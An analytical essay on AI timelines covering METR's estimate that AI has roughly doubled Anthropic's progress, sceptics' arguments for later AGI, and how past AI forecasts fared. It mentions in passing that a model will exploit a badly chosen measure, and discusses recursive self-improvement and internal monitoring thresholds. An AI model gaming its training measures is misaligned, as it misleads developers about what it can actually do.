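The main public evidence is a line that gets steeper. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that this version has more coding and multi-step computer tasks than Epoch's and less mathematics. METR calculated

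speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before then.

The result was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

Once unreleased models are included, the data no longer fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace. METR had scores for three internal models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As thezvi points out, one could still argue for a single jump from the public models alone.

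The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) that most of the variations still came out near two. METR judged the speed-up on well-specified tasks to be roughly twofold compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

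METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get this speed-up by increasing training computation faster than before. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that METR doubts any of them could have sustained it for a year. The speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with AI being the cause, although METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

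Staff told METR that AI mostly helps them do research and rarely does it alone. One researcher described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It also found no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

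### What readers have to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could state its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on anything removed. METR's conclusions did depend on removed material, which includes most of the evidence METR found most informative and, thezvi notes, the analysis of several bottlenecks. Readers can look for a similar acceleration in public benchmark scores, but they cannot work out for themselves whether AI's share is 80 percent or 40 percent.

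Seeing the full report might not settle the matter either. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to the German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence, and METR's team disagreed about the conclusions. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

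Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods, but the redactions also protect Anthropic from scrutiny.

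Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and many investors would be pleased that its progress had doubled, but the finding was also awkward for the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

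The August report matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and internal monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. It told the public that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2." According to Rodriguez, METR got 1.97 from the private numbers. Few readers would have guessed the figure was so close to two, and the uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than the difference. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged, in a filing for its share sale, that it has crossed the threshold. The company based this partly on what it expects from its next models.

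### How a doubling becomes a speed-up of 1.7

If progress is twice as fast and 80 percent of the acceleration is due to AI, the speed-up due to AI depends on how one divides the credit. The simplest way is to divide the increase:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8.

But the other causes alone would then have raised the pace to 1.2, so AI makes progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67, times as fast. If the causes multiply each other's effects instead, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, for a product of 2. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7, which is close to all three answers.

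The inputs matter much more than the method. This table uses the multiplying version and adds a column for an AI share of 50 percent, which is closer to what some critics believe.

| Overall speed-up | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, algorithms would have to improve (1.7 − 0.3) ÷ 0.7, or 2, times as fast, which requires 2^(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 3.2, times the labour. Even this is probably too low, because researchers who work much faster spend more of their time waiting for chips. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, by the economist Tadepalli (2026), uses a model of Greenblatt's in which researchers have to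 work seven times as fast for AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6. A large part of the dispute is about whether Anthropic's researchers have sped up by anywhere near that much.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's estimates had been rising before METR published. The company releases a technical document called a system card with each new model. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer unreleased models. Anthropic's figures don't independently confirm METR's, since they come from Anthropic's own benchmark data. McCandlish has promised a further report with the company's own analysis.

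In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research in August under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists them, which could still be true if Claude leads a quarter of the work but people make the most important decisions. McCandlish agrees that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the percentage also depends on how well Claude judges its own work.

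The largest figures come from employees. In October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. They gave these estimates through emoji reactions to informal Slack polls. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's. In May, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had similarly objected to the size of a staff survey and the framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research a lot before automating it completely.

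The amount of code employees produce is easier to measure, but it is harder to infer a speed-up from it. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculated that this implies coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as fast, under every economic model he tried. He assumed that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes long-winded code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

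OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that does, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs a lot of direction, since in October OpenAI's agents couldn't finish most four- to eight-hour research tasks on their own. OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress" towards that goal, The Indian Express reports.

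OpenAI also asked its researchers a better question than how much faster they feel. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. His conversion of headcount into speed roughly follows a square-root rule, since doubling the number of researchers helps less than doubling everyone's speed. If a team with 60 percent of its people and the latest AI is as good as the full team with the older model, AI has made the researchers

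√(1 ÷ 0.6) = 1.29

times as fast. By the same rule, a company whose researchers had become seven times as fast would rather lose 98 percent of them than its AI, since √(1 ÷ 0.02) is about 7. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade, and he is probably right.

In Greenblatt's model, gains like those at OpenAI would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. This underestimates AI's total effect because the researchers compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI. They also work at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be only slightly higher.

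### Has progress really doubled?

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the benchmark scores but attributes part of the recent rise to Mythos's training run, which was much larger than its predecessors'. A run like that usually gives a one-off jump in ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's index rose 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points in the following year. If five of the 19 came from the jump, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's own estimate is also 1.4, Rodriguez reports. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, so anyone who prefers Ord's figure has to discount evidence that Ord hasn't seen.

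METR also says it might have overestimated the speed-up, partly because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that is behind its rivals can speed up by catching up with them, which would explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals did.

Another reason is that the index, like METR's time horizons, measures tasks that are easy to check. The pace of progress could have doubled on those tasks and hardly changed on work that requires judgement. METR points out that benchmarks can also understate progress, since scores in mathematics haven't started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

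Ramez Naam argued in September that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat, which is hard to reconcile with AI greatly speeding up research. The October figures weaken his case, because the agents' success rate had risen sharply since March. But the tasks they could do reliably were barely longer than before, so Naam may still be right about the work a company could hand over to them without checking it.

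### Is AI the cause?

Even if progress has doubled, AI may not be responsible for most of the increase. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in computation for experiments. He thinks Anthropic has almost certainly given its researchers more chips, because a company should do so when its researchers become more productive. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment computation relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

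How much that explains depends on the size of the speed-up. If causes multiply, extra experiments would account for

log 1.24 ÷ log 2 = 31 percent

of a doubling, which is somewhat more than the 20 percent METR leaves for everything other than AI. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, they would account for log 1.24 ÷ log 1.4, or 64 percent. Tadepalli expects experiments to matter about as much as AI. His example doesn't get that far if METR's doubling is right, but it gets further if Ord's 1.4 is.

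One could reply that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips only because AI had made them more productive, so AI deserves some of that credit too. This seems fair as an account of the past year, but it is less helpful for predicting the next one, because Anthropic can run out of chips to move from other work to experiments, while its AI can keep getting better.

Tadepalli first examined METR's finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was largely convinced. By 22 November he had changed his mind, partly because of Google DeepMind. Six months earlier its public models were far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its new Gemini models do very well on benchmarks. If AI were now the main source of progress, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. But public models are weak evidence of what each company uses internally, and Tadepalli concedes that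 DeepMind probably still lags there. *My picture of the present in AI* also raises the possibility that most of DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's models under a deal for computing power, in which case Anthropic's AI may have helped its rival catch up.

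## Why do some researchers expect AGI to take decades?

People who expect AGI to take decades mostly accept that AI is improving fast at tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, on which METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled. They doubt that this improvement will lead to a system that can learn a new job, cope with the physical world or work alone for months. Results from 2026 have badly weakened one of their arguments, that current models can't work out anything unfamiliar, but have weakened the others much less.

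Late forecasts vary a lot. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. To be that confident, one needs a good argument that current methods lack something and must also be almost certain that nobody will find the missing piece by then.

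### The AAAI survey

People who doubt short timelines often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed the question to large language models, but the survey's wording covers every current approach. The survey got 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

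The figure may not describe all 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI. Those who answered the AGI questions may have had stronger opinions about AGI than the rest.

More importantly, the question wasn't about when AGI would arrive. Suppose a respondent gives scaling alone a 20 percent chance of producing AGI by 2035, and thinks that if scaling fails, there is a 50 percent chance that some new method will have worked by then. The total chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent, so this person would answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2035. Some researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll must have held similar views, because the share who thought AGI needed a breakthrough and the share who thought it would exist by 2031 add up to more than 100 percent.

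The meaning of "current" is also unclear. The AAAI's study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, as the first reasoning models came out. Some respondents may have counted those models as scaling and others as a new approach.

### Learning a new job

A new employee is often not much use at first but improves over the following months. A language model doesn't improve this way, because its knowledge is in its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its network's connections), which stop changing when training ends. Developers can't simply keep training it on each day's work, because new learning tends to overwrite the old. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the brain avoids this by storing new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, while another region changes slowly. Models have no equivalent. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and both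 Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have described it as a major obstacle to AGI.

Models also need far more examples than people do. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that they are about a millionth as efficient as people during training. François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC series of AI tests, argues that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, so a system could have a huge number of skills without being very intelligent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that current networks represent concepts as something like a glorified lookup table with gaps. He pointed out that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs by finding those gaps.

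The best reply is that inefficient training may not matter, because a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. The model can then learn within a conversation from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. If six months of work could fit in that window, the model might not need to change its weights. Dario Amodei takes roughly this view. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei places this kind of learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

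Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 tests a small version of this ability. It puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the AI has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 percent the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's context.

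This result is evidence against the view that current methods can't handle new problems. It also supports Amodei's view, because better handling of context closed most of the remaining gap. But a game takes far less time to learn than a job, and developers can build thousands of similar games for models to practice on. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In late November, Patel still thought that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

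### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He left Meta and founded a company called AMI to build "world models", systems that learn how the world works well enough to predict what an action will do. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, or a robot that can do a task without training for it, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

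He supports this with a calculation, which appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with about two megabytes a second reaching the brain through the optic nerves. So

text: 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

vision: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes.

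LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The calculation is correct but doesn't establish that. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth grow up to be intelligent without seeing anything. They still touch things and move around, so LeCun could be right that a mind has to learn by acting. But developers no longer train only on text, and an AI can act in a simulated world. ARC-AGI-3 requires an AI to predict what its moves will do in a world it has never seen, and models got much better at that in 2026, although those worlds are very small and orderly.

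The slow progress in robotics that LeCun points to is a good reason to expect a late date for HLMI or full automation of labour, which both include physical work, but a weaker reason to expect AGI late. He accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics. If they became equally good at other computer work, they could reach AGI as most forecasters define it, even if no robot could make a bed. The AAAI's panel also had doubts about current methods, but in its chapter on robots it found no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied agents that perform as well as people.

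### Checkable answers and judgement

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check whether an answer is right. In early 2025 many people hoped that models trained this way on mathematics and code would also get better at messier work. According to 80,000 Hours, this mostly didn't happen. The new models reasoned much better, but they still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. One senior employee at an AI company lengthened his timeline as a result. Around the end of the year, models did get better at working on their own, apparently because Anthropic had trained them specifically to do so.

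Patel points out that even a checkable task can be hard to train on. It is easy to check whether an AI has ordered the right item from a shop, but AI has progressed much more slowly at using ordinary software than at coding. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a programming problem, but Amazon will block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. The developer first has to build a copy of the website, which takes a lot of labour. Many jobs would be even harder to train on. For example, nobody can rerun a company's last five years a thousand times to find out which decisions were good.

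Amodei replies that models do generalise beyond the tasks they trained on. He gives a 90 percent chance that "a country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years, and thinks that even if it doesn't, AI will be able to do all tasks with checkable answers. Zvi adds that more tasks qualify than one might think, because people can often check the parts of a larger task. One of Amodei's remaining doubts is whether AI can do tasks without checkable answers, so he partly agrees with the sceptics about what could go wrong.

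Mathematics is the best evidence of how far AI can get on checkable problems. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and were solving open problems in 2026. That autumn, OpenAI said a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

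Toby Ord objects that proofs are only part of mathematics, and sees "very little evidence that [AI systems] can ask powerful questions". Patel answers that AI has achieved all this without being able to ask such questions, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes its models better, which it can measure. He cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose main component, attention, was already known. A friend of his thinks researchers could have combined the parts two years earlier.

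Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that choosing what to measure is most of the work of making AGI, because a model will exploit a badly chosen measure. Patel suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters a new video game. The first is hard to cheat on, but models improved at it for years and still couldn't book a flight. The second would stop testing unfamiliar tasks if companies trained their models on enough video games. So Wu's objection is still a good one, though it matters less if progress on a few crude measures is enough to speed up AI research.

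The most dramatic claim about AI in mathematics should not count as evidence yet. On 21 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, made with Claude's help. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that mathematicians were still checking the proof two days later. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the announcement as a sign that AI no longer lacks the intelligence to surpass people in every field, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation." But many people who expect AGI late could accept that list, because they think those things will take decades. Even a correct proof would answer a question that a person had already stated exactly in 1859.

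The evidence from less well-defined work is much weaker. METR got no useful test designs from the models it asked. Patel himself says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't do his video editor's job. That is one employer's experience, but the contrast is hard to explain if mathematical ability carries over easily to other work.

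### Mistakes over long tasks

Small error rates matter a lot in long jobs. If an AI has a 99 percent chance of getting through each hour without a fatal mistake, its chance of finishing a working month of 167 hours is 0.99¹⁶⁷, or about 19 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finishing the month, it would have to make such mistakes about 16 times less often. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, gave a similar reason in October 2025 for expecting useful agents to take a decade. In his experience, each extra nine of reliability, from 90 to 99 percent and then to 99.9, takes about as much work as the one before.

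The reply is that mistakes don't have to be fatal. A programmer makes mistakes every day and finds most of them, and an agent can also run tests and try again. METR's results suggest that accumulating mistakes aren't the main problem anyway. If Claude Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate per hour, its 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80 percent horizon of

289 minutes × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) = 93 minutes.

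METR measured 27 minutes, so the model was failing many short tasks that it would have finished if its error rate were constant. This was probably because it was bad at particular kinds of task. Developers can train it on those tasks if they can check the answers. If they can't, reliability becomes part of the problem of judgement, because an agent that can't tell good work from bad can't correct itself.

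Recent evidence is mixed. The 50 percent horizon on METR's tasks kept growing fast in early 2026. But the estimated 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks barely rose between March and October, which suggests little progress towards an AI that a company could leave to work unsupervised for a month.

### The rising price of improvement

Ord has made the most detailed argument that AI progress will slow because its recent sources are running out. 80,000 Hours reports that more than two thirds of the gain from reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. Going from no thinking time to a minute was practical, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give every ordinary question ten minutes or a hundred. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human engineer.

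Companies can spend more on reinforcement learning instead, but Ord estimates that it may use computation only a millionth as efficiently as training on text. An invented example shows how the gap could be so large. Suppose a model succeeds at one attempt in a hundred, and each attempt is 100,000 tokens long. The information in learning whether an attempt succeeded is, on average,

−0.01 × log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 = 0.08 bits.

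If ordinary training yields one bit per token, the same amount of text would give 100,000 bits, over a million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because learning that a proof works can be far more useful than learning the next word of a web page. But it explains why a company can't keep scaling up this kind of training a thousandfold.

The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that companies will keep using the same methods. They have already moved from training on more text to training on human feedback, and then to reasoning, finding something new to scale up each time the old gains shrank. For this reason, 80,000 Hours says it doubts its own case for expecting a slowdown. Efficiency also helps. If the cost of running a model of given ability falls threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for training, ten times as much thinking will cost the same in about two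 years.

The slowdown many people expected in 2026 hasn't appeared, and even by Ord's cautious estimate, Anthropic's progress is speeding up. But companies can't keep increasing spending indefinitely, so his argument could still prove right later in the decade.

### Who has changed their mind

Patel is the most prominent recent convert to shorter timelines. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that he expected it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind because he decided that models could become excellent AI researchers without the abilities he used to say they lacked, and that their research would then supply those abilities. His new forecast therefore depends on an intelligence explosion, and someone who doubts that AI research can speed up that much has no reason to adopt it.

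Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents in December 2025, but he was writing about programming and gave no new date for AGI. In Seoul, LeCun repeated the case he has made for years. Gary Marcus still thinks people are reading too much into progress on tests. Erdil holds a middle position, with a median of 2040. He gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it over 50 percent.

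Many of the people who changed their minds in November were reacting to the same METR report, so their changes of mind are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be. thezvi complains that they should have changed their minds months earlier, and still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

### What would settle it

Some arguments for a late date have already failed a test. In early 2025, some respondents to the AAAI survey took the absence of GPT-5 as a sign that progress had stalled, according to Live Science, but OpenAI released it that August. People can check predictions based on the remaining arguments over the next year or two.

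| Observation | Evidence for a late date | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| An AI works at one job for six months | It needs the same corrections in the last month as in the first | It improves about as much as a new employee |
| OpenAI's agents do longer research tasks | Their 80 percent horizon stays under an hour | It doubles every few months, as the 50 percent horizon has |
| Someone releases a test of unfamiliar tasks | New models start near zero and improve only after developers train on similar tasks | New models do well on the first day |
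| AI does mathematics | It proves what people ask it to prove | It poses questions that mathematicians choose to work on |
| Companies reach the limits of reinforcement learning | Progress slows in 2027 or 2028 | Another method keeps up the pace |

Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His median forecast for AGI is still 2040, so on his view neither achievement would show that AGI was close. They would be a much bigger problem for LeCun's view than for Erdil's if a language model controlled the robot.

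## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

By the definitions most forecasters use, every prediction that human-level AI would arrive by a date now past has been wrong. Since about 2022, however, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI systems' test scores and mathematical achievements, and AI companies' revenue. Neither record is much help in judging whether today's AGI forecasts are too early or too late.

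### The early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His confidence came largely from those programs, which he thought proved theorems and solved puzzles in much the same way as people. He expected the same approach to work for the rest of human thought. But proving theorems turned out to be among the easier things to program, and in 1985 no machine could follow a child's story.

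Around the time he proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good wrote that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He got the date wrong but was roughly right about the method. He expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, which is a fair description of today's AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites an earlier forecast of Good's as an example of a forecast based simply on the predictor's feelings.

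Famous failed forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember the boldest predictions. Hardly anyone quotes the survey of computer scientists that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, ran in the early 1970s. Most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. Michie's whole survey counted as one prediction.

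Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, and so did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the work seem important but late enough that nobody can prove the predictor wrong during their career. The data didn't support the rival theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

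Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016) found that this was a mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Their spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert, and they had apparently used one that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then redid the comparison using people's actual fields.

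| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference doesn't mean that AGI researchers know more. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away remained after the correction in every group except the "everyone else" group.

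AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the 95 predictions to 65. The mean date moved from 2040 to 2046, but the median stayed at 2030. With a median that late, many of the predicted dates have not yet passed, which is a good reason not to treat the dataset as a list of failures.

A forecaster who always gives the same number of years until AGI can be too early at first and too late later on. Suppose someone predicts every year from 1950 that AGI is twenty years away, and it arrives in 2030. Of the 80 predictions, the 55 made before 2005 are more than five years too early, the next 11 are within five years of the correct date, and the last 14 are more than five years too late. So the fact that earlier predictions were too early doesn't show that the next one will be.

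### Forecasts that people can now check

The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked about 32 narrower milestones as well as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the milestone forecasts seven years later and judged the overall pace they predicted "just right". That is surprisingly accurate, given that Planned Obsolescence reports that machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most others underestimated language models in 2022 and 2023. Forecasts can be right on average across 32 milestones and still badly misjudge the few that matter most.

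The largest recent forecasting error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct, AI solved one about 28 years earlier than that. Mathematicians may take several years to check the proof, but AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October 2026.

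The best-designed test so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute has scored 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
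| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' chance of seeing all of them would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003,

or about one in 32,000. For the experts it would be about one in 500. But the results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models produced all of them. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more, but this was closer to one large mistake than to four.

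Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than the rule. Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress too. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

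AI enthusiasts did better at forecasting AI progress. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
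| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were close on three of the five benchmarks and too optimistic about software fixes. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, yet they predicted only about half the actual revenue. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But even if they had assumed that revenue would triple from the correct $6.4 billion, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

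### Grading *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario makes many predictions, so people can check it long before its final date. *AI 2027* is the best-known example, but its authors are also its main graders. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that, on quantitative measures, progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, AI agents that could do online errands appeared but few people used them, as the scenario predicted.

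*AI 2027* overestimated some measures of progress and underestimated others. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104 percent of the pace implied by the model behind the scenario, but at 66 percent of the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error.

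The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. To keep these from dominating, the paper averages by category, which gives 58 to 66 percent. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

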